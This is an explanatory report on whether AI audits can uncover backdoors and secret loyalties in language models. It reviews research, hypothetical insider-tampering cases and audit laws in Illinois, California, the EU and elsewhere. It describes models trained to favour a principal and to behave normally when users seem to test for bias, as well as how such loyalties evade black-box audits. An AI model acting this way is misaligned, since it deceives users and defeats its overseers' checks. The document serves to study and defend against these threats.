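# Can AI audits test a model for hidden loyalties and backdoors, or only check the developer's compliance?

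## What an audit can examine: the developer or the model

An AI audit is an independent examination of an artificial intelligence system, or of the organisation that builds it, ending in an opinion that others can rely on. The practice borrows from financial accounting, where an outsider inspects the books because investors cannot. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, "audit" can mean two different activities. An *organisational audit* checks a developer's policies, records, controls and conduct against a law, a standard or the developer's own commitments. A *model audit* examines the trained model, through its behaviour or the numbers inside it.

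The difference between auditing a developer and auditing its model matters most when the developer's paperwork is in order but someone has trained the model to serve a hidden interest or to misbehave when it receives a particular signal. Whether auditors could discover this under current laws and agreements is both a legal and a technical question.

### Auditing, evaluation and verification

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander and colleagues (2023) proposed governance audits of the companies that develop language models, model audits of the models themselves, and application audits of the products that other firms build on them. They thought that checking compliance alone was unlikely to give adequate assurance. A compliance audit needs a fixed standard to compare against, and language models did not yet have one in 2023. In a risk audit, auditors ask open-ended questions about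 how a system works, and searching for a deliberately hidden behaviour is this kind of work.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the organisational side further into governance (who decides, who can stop a release) and the technical systems around the model (access controls, logging, protection of stored files). They also compare the costs of governance and model audits. A governance audit relies on interviews and document review, does not disrupt release schedules, and stays valid for a long time because decision rights seldom change. A model audit needs scarce specialists and repeated testing, and its findings become outdated as models and attack techniques change. A developer or regulator that wants a cheap audit will therefore tend to choose an organisational one, whatever the risk in question.

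*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between verification, evaluation and auditing. *Verification* is confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used for training. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or an organisation. An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. A developer can evaluate its own model without an audit taking place. An audit may draw on both verification and evaluation, but an auditor with a narrow enough brief can complete one without querying the model.

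Model audits have a drawback too, because they rely on the tested model being the one in use, and that is a fact about the organisation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus mainly on the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead about the rest. A developer keeps many versions of a model at once, including research copies, previews for partners and variants for particular customers. An auditor may test the public version thoroughly and never hear of a riskier one that the developer uses internally. Filters, instructions and connected tools also change after the test.

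### Why nobody can read a model like a program

A language model turns input text into numbers, combines them with other numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. The *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and a large model has billions of them. Nobody writes them by hand. A training procedure repeatedly compares the model's predictions with example text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing a particular input, so they change with each input while the weights stay the same.

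If a programmer wrote ordinary software to insert a security flaw whenever the year is 2026, the program would contain a line comparing the year with 2026, and a reviewer could search for it. A model trained to do the same contains no such line. It runs on the same software as a version without the flaw-inserting behavior, and only the weights differ, usually by small amounts spread over a great many of them. Those weights also take part in unrelated tasks. Mökander and colleagues write that an auditor can review the source code of older, rule-based AI, but for a language model has to ask how the developer designed it, what data went into it and how it performs on tests.

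How much an auditor can examine depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) defines *black-box* access as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. *White-box* access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations, and train the model further as an experiment. Grey-box access lies in between, and "outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, so an auditor may have all of the model's weights and still not know what it was trained on.

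The same paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system, and because the system's answers are faithful to how it would behave in practice. That is right, but the answers are faithful only for the inputs that the auditor tried. A behaviour triggered only by an unusual input does not change the answers to other inputs.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

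A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the *trigger*, is present in the input. The trigger might be a string of characters, a date or a topic. The attacker usually chooses both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that only about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights.

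A *secret loyalty* is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the *principal*, which may be a state, a company or a single executive. Joe Kwon (2026), in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, writes that, unlike with a standard backdoor, the attacker specifies a goal and the model works out which actions serve it and when to take them. The equivalent of a backdoor's trigger is then an *activation condition*, a kind of situation that need not be marked by a fixed string of characters.

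Loyalties vary along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises as activation breadth and action breadth. Activation can run from one signal chosen by the attacker to a continuous assessment of every conversation. Action can run from one fixed response to whatever the model judges useful. Two invented cases mark the extremes:

- **Narrow on both.** A coding model leaves out one password check whenever a file contains a certain nine-character comment. The omission gives a foreign intelligence service a way into the finished software. In its mechanics this is an ordinary backdoor that happens to have a beneficiary.
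- **Broad on both.** A general assistant favours a shipping company in any task where the company has something at stake. It softens a paragraph in a journalist's draft, ranks a rival's bid lower, and forgets to mention a safety record. When a user seems to be checking for bias, it does none of this.

The dimensions can also vary independently. A password might trigger behaviour that the model then adapts to the situation, or a model might recommend the same bank in every conversation about money.

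Lamerton and Roger built examples nearer the narrow end. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), they trained versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user showed extreme views pointing that way. Under their statistical definition, a loyal model is more likely than the unaltered model to produce outputs favouring the principal when the activation condition is present, and should otherwise behave the same. They had to train for this narrowness. A version trained only on conversations in which it was meant to act also acted for other politicians in 19% of the test conversations about them. Adding examples in which the model refuses reduced that to 1% or less.

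It is less clear how hard the broad kind is to make. Kwon expects it to need more training data than a backdoor, because the model must pursue a goal in situations the data never covered. A commenter on his essay objected that a large model already knows who the powerful actors are, what they want and how a disloyal employee behaves, so training only has to connect a cue to a role the model can already play. Kwon agreed that the model has this knowledge but maintained that getting it to pursue a goal robustly is harder than getting it to play a role. Neither could cite an experiment that settles the question.

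#### Open preferences and accidents

A developer may set out how it wants its model to behave in a model specification, a published document on intended behaviour. A model that recommends its maker's products because the specification includes this behaviour has a disclosed loyalty, which customers can object to and regulators can read about. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with disclosed loyalties, but that technical methods are necessary for undisclosed ones.

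Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* uses a stricter definition, under which the loyalty must also be difficult to uncover. Non-disclosure is the better test for an auditor, because under the stricter definition a loyalty that a competent audit found at once would not count as a secret loyalty.

Unintended misalignment is a different problem from deliberate tampering. Training can give a model aims its developer never chose, possibly including favouring a person. xAI's Grok 4, which looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, may be an example. A 2026 LessWrong essay on secret loyalties and other hidden motives describes what changes when someone acts deliberately. An attacker has to reach the model through its training data, feedback or stored weights, and may leave traces in logs, files and commit histories. Fear of punishment may also deter an attacker, though it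 has no effect on a training process. However, an attacker who knows which tests the auditor will run can run them in advance and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

### An insider and a clean audit

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model to help governments compare bids from suppliers. The engineer who runs the last stage of training has a private arrangement with one supplier. She adds 3,000 conversations to a training set of 600,000, and in each one the model reads several bids and gives that supplier the benefit of the doubt on delivery risk. A colleague reads 100 randomly chosen conversations, as the policy requires, and signs off. His sample has about a 39% chance of containing at least one of hers, and he would be unlikely to find a single favorable judgment of one supplier odd. The developer then records a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and releases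 the model.

The organisational auditor finds a written policy on changes to training data, access logs that show only authorised staff, both signatures, and a released file whose fingerprint matches the approved one. The model still favours the supplier, even though these findings are accurate and the auditor is right that the developer followed its procedures.

The controls are still useful against a different attack, in which the engineer leaves the training data alone, makes an altered copy of the model elsewhere, and swaps it for the approved file just before release.

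| Check | Altered data, approved in the normal way | Weights swapped after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading policies and sign-offs | No | No |
| Access logs | No, she had authority | Yes, if the log is complete and she could not edit it |
| Fingerprint of the weights | No, the altered file is the approved one | Yes |
| Searching the training data for favoured suppliers | Possibly | No, the data are clean |
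| Standard safety and capability tests | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Same bids with the supplier names exchanged | Possibly, if the auditor tries this task and this supplier | Possibly, on the same condition |
| Examining weights and activations | Possibly, depending on the method | Possibly, depending on the method |

The fingerprint, the log and the joint sign-off protect what *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) calls integrity, meaning that no actor can make unauthorised or secret edits to the weights, the training data or the training infrastructure. These measures work best against people without authority. The essay's main concern is company leadership and state actors, because senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems directly and bypass monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and similarly caution that the two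 feasible now are less likely to catch deliberate deception than honest error.

Organisations with the right documents have still failed in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which in 2017 had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. A technical inspector could at least have checked Equifax's servers against a list of known flaws. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty has no such list, and would have to guess the task and the beneficiary or find some trace of them inside the model.

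The question about audits therefore divides into three:

1. Do the laws, standards and agreements now in force *require* an auditor to test the trained model for hidden behaviour, or can the auditor satisfy them by examining the developer?
2. Where they do not require such tests, do they *permit* them, by giving the auditor enough access to the model, its training data and the people who made it?
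3. If an auditor had that access and used it, would the tests *work*: how often would they find a planted behaviour, and how often would they raise an alarm over a model that has none?

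## What current audit laws and agreements ask auditors to check

No law or agreement adopted by late October 2026 requires auditors to search a model for backdoors or secret loyalties. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, but that audit checks whether they comply with the law. California has defined a type of audit and will register the people who sell it, but doesn't require anyone to get one. European Union officials have the power to test a model themselves but don't have to use it. Six American companies have made a non-binding promise to have outsiders assess their safety controls. How much access an auditor could get to the model itself depends on the exact wording of each law or agreement.

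### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

Illinois was the third American state, after California and New York, to regulate *frontier models*, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws follow one template, but Illinois added features, including a compulsory outside audit.

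Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The requirements centre on a *frontier AI framework*, a document that the developer must write, publish and follow. It must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally.

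The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority over them. The report must also describe the audit's methodology and the information the auditor reviewed. It doesn't have to include any findings about the model. An auditor may test the model, but could also complete the report without running it.

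The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. The Act mentions model weights in its definitions and in the security duty, but not in the access clause. An auditor could argue that weights are "materials", and that nobody can confirm a claimed test result without repeating the test. The developer's lawyers would probably answer that the audit concerns compliance, for which the test records are enough. The lawyers' argument seems stronger unless the framework contains a promise about the model that cannot be checked from records alone. No court has ruled on the question, since no audit is due before 2028.

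The developer pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

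#### Where a planted behaviour falls under the Illinois Act

The framework covers only *catastrophic risk*. The Act's definition requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The bid-comparing model in the previous section, which quietly favours one supplier, would waste public money across many small tenders and fall far short of this threshold. A coding model that gave a foreign intelligence service access to the systems of several large banks might reach it.

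One clause does cover tampering, requiring the framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. An auditor checking this would look for access logs and fingerprints that reveal whether the approved weights were swapped. The clause fits poorly when an engineer biases the training data and a colleague approves the change, because the change is then authorised, and it fits even worse when the chief executive ordered it.

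The Act's list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, has a similar gap. It includes a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that deceives customers on behalf of the developer's leadership would not meet that description.

Employees may be a better source than documents. The Act protects employees who tell the state about violations or catastrophic dangers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and they need not share a report with an executive accused in it. But the Act protects only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, so a data engineer who notices something strange in a training set might not be covered.

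### California and New York

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both leave the checking to the developer. Neither requires an outside auditor, so the question of what an auditor may access does not arise. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says they mainly require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts both laws with the yearly outside audit in Illinois.

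In September 2026 California's governor signed two further laws about auditors. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines a covered AI audit as "an audit conducted to assess internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for a model and needs in order to comply with state law. An earlier version, quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis, began "An audit of an AI system or model" and also included assessments of a model against an advanced safety standard. Legislators therefore changed what is audited from the model to the company's arrangements around it. "Systems" could still include technical safeguards such as filters and monitors, which an auditor might test by attacking them. But a hidden loyalty or backdoor planted in the weights is not a control, and the enacted definition seems not to require an auditor to look for one.

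SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and the agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of a model in operation. A group that specialises in testing models could therefore earn the designation through that expertise. The designation would not give it the right to test any model, because the law expressly allows developers not to hire such an organisation.

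SB 813 still gives developers one reason to pay for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit that meets a recognised standard will be relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A developer that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to commission the audit the standard describes, but little reason to commission a deeper one.

The companion law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) uses the same definition. From January 1, 2029, it forbids unregistered people to sell or conduct covered audits. The auditor gives the report to the client, and nobody has to publish it. The auditor has no statutory right of access, but must disclose "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". This disclosure is useful if the client agrees to a model audit and then withholds the weights. But if the two sides agreed from the start on a review of controls, the auditor can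 reasonably say that the missing weights are not a gap.

AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants as meeting its reporting rules if they cover the required subjects and follow their own professional standards, which suggests that legislators had accounting-style engagements in mind. A laboratory that searches a model for backdoors on behalf of a buyer, without assessing compliance with state law, seems to fall outside the definition. California would not require that work or make the laboratory register to do it.

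### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed what Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a one-page voluntary agreement. Its main commitments appear in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company promises four layers of control:

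1. Internal controls that monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

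*Alignment* is the degree to which a model pursues the aims that people meant it to have, so a secret loyalty is a failure of alignment. The Accord therefore comes closer to covering secret loyalties than the Illinois Act does. But the same sentence directs the monitoring towards areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and towards keeping models from hacking into systems. The outside auditor assesses the company's controls, and the company can decide whether that assessment includes testing a model.

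"As intended" is also a weak standard against a powerful insider. A chief executive could design the monitoring to miss his own changes to the model, and it would still meet the standard because it operates as he intended.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories are to work out standards at regular meetings. The four commitments do not cover the auditor's access, fee or freedom to publish.

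The federal government has a second voluntary scheme that concerns models more directly. In June 2026 the president ordered a procedure for officials to examine frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish the terms, which only participating companies would see. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the process includes checks for planted behaviour.

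### The European Union

Of current laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to providing for model audits. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable class, to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, either to judge compliance when the documents it has obtained are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

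The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs, so API access amounts to black-box access. The article does not mention weights, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026.

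Article 92 is an enforcement power that officials use case by case. Customers cannot invoke it, and a model may be released and retired without the AI Office ever evaluating it. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the Act does not explicitly call for audits of companies' evaluation procedures, although some readers think it implies them.

Outside testing is more routine under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must bring in qualified external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they make a real effort to find evaluators and fail. After release,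 they must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

So the Code does require outsiders to test models, but only for these four risks. A loyalty that works by steering users' political opinions could count as harmful manipulation, and an evaluator could choose to look for it, but the Code doesn't require that search. It treats insiders as a security threat to guard against, and doesn't require evaluators to check the finished model for anything insiders may have planted.

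The Act's closest wording to "backdoor" is in Article 15, which requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen loan applicants, to take appropriate measures against attackers who manipulate training data or pre-trained components. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment alone, although Kahn describes it as external. The duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, and comparing suppliers' bids is not on the list of high-risk uses.

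### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying a management system

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is the clearest example of a purely organisational audit. The standard sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certification body reads the documents, interviews staff, samples records to see whether people follow the procedures, and returns for yearly surveillance visits in a three-year cycle. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification.

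Some of the standard's controls concern models. For example, an organisation has to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems and how it records where its data came from. The certifier checks that the organisation has set such measures and applies them. The standard doesn't set a score that models must reach or prohibit any model behaviour. The certificate applies to the management system, not to any model, and failing to include a search for hidden loyalties in the measures would not by itself count against certification.

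### What each instrument requires

Below, "permitted" means that an auditor may test the model if the developer agrees or, under Article 92, if officials choose to.

| Instrument and start | What the outsider examines | Tests of the model | Access | Payment and publication | Planted behaviour and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, January 2028 | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework | Permitted | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Developer pays; redacted report is public | No mention of backdoors or loyalties; weights only as a security matter |
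| California SB 813, criteria due by January 2028 | Internal controls, processes or systems | Permitted; audit is optional | No guarantee | Client may pay market rates; no duty to publish findings | No mention of either |
| California AB 1405, January 2029 | Same as SB 813 | Permitted; audit is optional | No guarantee, but auditor must disclose gaps | Client may pay; report goes to client | No mention of either |
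| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | No compulsory outside audit | None by outsiders | None | Developer publishes its own documents | Weights as a security matter |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, August 2026 | Provider's compliance, or a systemic risk | Permitted | API, other technical means, source code | Commission acts or appoints experts; no duty to publish | Not in Article 92; Article 15 covers manipulated training data in high-risk systems |
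| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter, for signatories | Four named systemic risks | Required, with exceptions | Most capable and least restricted versions | Free access after release; summaries where necessary | Insider threats as a security matter |
| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Permitted | No terms | No terms; reports go to a board committee | "Alignment" is the nearest word |
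| ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 | The organisation's management system | Not required | Evidence within the certificate's scope | Client pays; certificate, no public findings | No mention of either |

### How a developer's own promises set the depth of the audit

A compliance audit can still cover testing of the model indirectly. Mökander and colleagues objected in 2023 that such audits need a fixed standard and that language models had none. Illinois addresses this by having the developer write part of the standard. If the developer promises in its framework to run a particular test on each new model, it must run the test, the auditor must check that it did, and the state can penalize it if it did not. The Act lists the topics a framework must address but sets almost no minimum for what the developer must commit to on each, so a developer that leaves hidden loyalties out of its framework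 has no commitment under it to test for them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) is one such document. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. Staff test whether a model has reached either threshold, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and the planned safeguards before leadership decides on release.

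Suppose another developer adopted this text as the core of its Illinois framework and then released the bid-comparing model. The auditor would find the promised capability tests on file. Their results would be ordinary, because favouring a supplier does not make a model better at designing pathogens or breaking into networks. She would also find minutes showing that the advisory group had met and reviewed the results. If the model had reached a High threshold, she would also check who could alter the weights and find that the engineer had permission to do so.

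The framework comes closest to covering hidden behaviour in its "research categories", which include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards. These categories have no High or Critical thresholds, so an auditor has much less to hold the developer to. She could correctly report substantial compliance even if the model still favoured the supplier.

The result could differ if the framework also included, for example, a commitment to have an outside team with access to the weights search for undisclosed loyalties before each release and report what it found. The auditor could then confirm that a team had done the work, read its report to see whether the evidence supported the conclusion, or have someone repeat part of the search on the released model. To repeat the search, she would have a far stronger claim that the weights are "reasonably necessary" materials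 than she would without the commitment.

The Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so a promise to look for commercial favouritism might fall outside the definition, and so outside the audit. A drafter would do better to tie the search to a risk the Act covers, such as a model that evades its user's control or commits large-scale theft by false pretences.

The penalties also discourage such promises. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to leave out tests it is not sure it can carry out well, such as a search for hidden loyalties. Private contracts may therefore require tests of the model itself sooner than statutes do. Kahn reports that Miles Brundage, whose institute AVERI promotes frontier AI audits, expects corporate customers, insurers and investors to begin demanding them. A government buying the bid-comparing model could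 already require, in the purchase contract, a test that swaps the supplier names.

### Changes expected after October 2026

California's governor has also assembled a group of experts on AI auditing. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the group will recommend whether the state should require evaluators embedded inside the leading companies and whether it should set standards for an adequate AI audit. Its report is due in November 2026. A recommended standard could include tests of the model, and the state agency working on SB 813's criteria could draw on it. But the definition of a covered audit would still refer to internal controls until legislators changed it.

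Virginia is at an earlier stage. A 2026 law, HB 797, directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors, and a bill is possible in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The proposed Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law, and one of the House AI caucus's leaders called in September for a committee vote. On October 4, the president announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. A federal law could replace the Illinois audit in practice, because Illinois lets developers comply through a designated federal law instead, provided that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

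### Should audits begin with the organisation?

There is a good case for starting with checks of the developer's compliance, as these laws do. An auditor can establish whether a developer kept its logs, obtained both signatures and ran the tests it promised, and two competent auditors would mostly agree on the answers. No comparable checks exist for the model itself. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that the field has no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. The Illinois requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" therefore has a fairly clear meaning for a review of controls, but hardly any for a search for secret loyalties.

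The available skills also favor checking controls over testing models. Accounting and certification firms already employ people who can review controls, but few people can examine a model's internal activity, and developers can usually pay them more than auditors can. Brundage suggests combining staff from audit firms, security testers, safety nonprofits and universities. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team should have a counterpart for each role on the development team, and that a role without one cannot be audited. By that standard, a team without someone who has done late-stage training could not properly audit the engineer who planted the supplier bias.

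Many risks also lie outside any one model, such as stolen weights, a riskier version in internal use, or managers rewarded for releasing early. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues recommend that auditors examine the incentives inside AI companies as well as the technology. Incentives are also relevant to hidden loyalties, because someone has to want the model to have one. Chiodo adds that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. In the bid-comparison case, the sign-off sheet shows that a colleague approved the data, but talking to him might reveal that he didn't know what to look for.

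Others object that audits of this kind certify paperwork. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done to satisfy a legal requirement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the state's two auditor laws, worries about companies testing models as a performance for the public, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent it. Both could be right, because companies mostly do what a requirement specifies. The Illinois Act specifies compliance and controls, so developers will probably produce good evidence of both.

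Supporters often compare AI audits with financial ones. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for these laws, points out that accounting firms stake their reputations on the figures they approve, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. But financial auditors don't only review procedures. They also count goods in the warehouse and ask the bank to confirm the balance, because a company with excellent stock-counting procedures can still be missing stock. An AI audit that only reviews the developer's controls doesn't include this kind of direct check.

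It still makes sense to start with the organisation, because testing the wrong version of a model is of little use and only the organisation's records can show which version is in use. But the audit may end there while its readers assume that the model was tested too. In Illinois, the published report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, subject to redactions. For a reader concerned about hidden loyalties, that description is the first place to check whether anyone tested the model.

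## The access and independence an auditor needs to test a model

How thoroughly an auditor can test the model itself, and not only the developer's compliance, depends on her access. She could do much more with the weights, the training data and time with the staff than with an ordinary user account, but the developer would have to trust her with material that competitors would pay a great deal for. She also needs to be free to publish what she finds, which depends partly on who chose her and who pays her.

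### Seven kinds of access

The table below lists kinds of access, roughly from least to most burdensome for the developer. It adapts a list in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and adds staff interviews, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend. The last column applies each kind of access to the bid-comparing model that an engineer trained to favour one supplier.

| Access | Tests it makes possible | Use on the bid-comparing model |
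|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error | Exchange the supplier names and compare the recommendations |
| Output probabilities | Searches guided by how close the model came to a different answer | Measure shifts too small to change most answers |
| Activations | Checks on what information the model represents internally | Look for a signal that appears when the supplier stands to gain |
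| Weights | Searches that calculate which change of input would most alter the answer | Find the wording that most improves the supplier's ranking |
| Fine-tuning rights | Further training, to see whether a dormant behaviour comes out | Train the model briefly on other tasks and repeat the name exchange |
| Training data and logs | Searches for planted examples and for whoever added them | Count how often the training conversations favour each supplier |
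| Staff interviews | Leads on unrecorded decisions and unlisted versions | Ask the colleague who signed off the data what he looked for |

Access to output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of test runs an auditor needs. Suppose a model must answer with one letter, and its probability of choosing bid A is 62% when A carries the favoured supplier's name and 55% when the names are swapped. An auditor who sees only the answers would need nearly 800 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If she could see the probabilities, she could read both figures from one run of each version. She would still have to try other bids before concluding that the model favours that supplier.

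An auditor with access to the weights can calculate a *gradient*, which shows how much, and in which direction, an output changes when a number inside the model changes slightly. She can then use the gradient to search for inputs that produce a suspicious answer, instead of guessing. This works less well for text than for images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Auditors can avoid this problem by altering the model's internal numbers directly, which makes some failures, possibly including backdoors, easier to find.

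The order is only approximate. A developer could open its training data and keep the weights closed. That might be the better choice for the bid-comparing model, because a count across the whole training set could reveal the pattern that the colleague's spot check missed.

### The argument against black-box audits

Much of the current debate about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. When it appeared in 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading private models relied on queries and limited documentation. Some in the industry opposed deeper access. In 2021, Google told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated.

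Its central argument is that an auditor can find failures by querying a model but can't rule them out. However many harmless answers she gets, she still has to make assumptions about how the model behaves on inputs she hasn't tried. She also has to guess which queries might trigger a backdoor, and the developer may have trained the model to pass the obvious ones. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations often don't match how it produced them.

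Casper et al. illustrate the value of internal access with a model that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect examples of flattery or its absence. If she can also see the model's activations, she can train a simple classifier on them to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, which is stronger evidence against flattery than any number of fair answers.

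The example applies only partly to a hidden loyalty. The supplier's name appears in the bid, so the model has to represent it whether or not the model is loyal. The auditor would have to show that the name affects the ranking, which is much harder than showing that the model represents it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts more weight on the advantages of black-box audits, which work on any model regardless of its internal design and carry less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access. A deliberately hidden behaviour seems a clear case, because whoever hid it will have anticipated ordinary queries. But the argument for white-box access shows only that it makes more tests possible, and the 2024 paper concedes that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Experiments are needed to establish how much they help, and researchers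 have since run a blind trial in which teams had different access to the model.

### Opening a model without losing it

Developers' main objection is that outsiders might leak the weights. A thief with a copy could run the model without its safeguards, and a rival with a copy would save the cost of training its own model.

Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run white-box tests without holding a copy of the model. The developer can provide software that runs the auditor's code on the model and returns only the results. In their comparison, this allows every test that full access allows and prevents only copying the weights. Alternatively, the auditor can develop tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer can then run them on the real ones. Neither method is completely safe, because certain results, such as the weights multiplied by the activations, could let someone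 reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to settle any disputes.

An auditor who needs unrestricted access can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends its inspectors, more than 300 people from about 80 countries, to nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules add a legal deterrent to leaks, as they do in financial auditing. According to the paper, developers already run a similar risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

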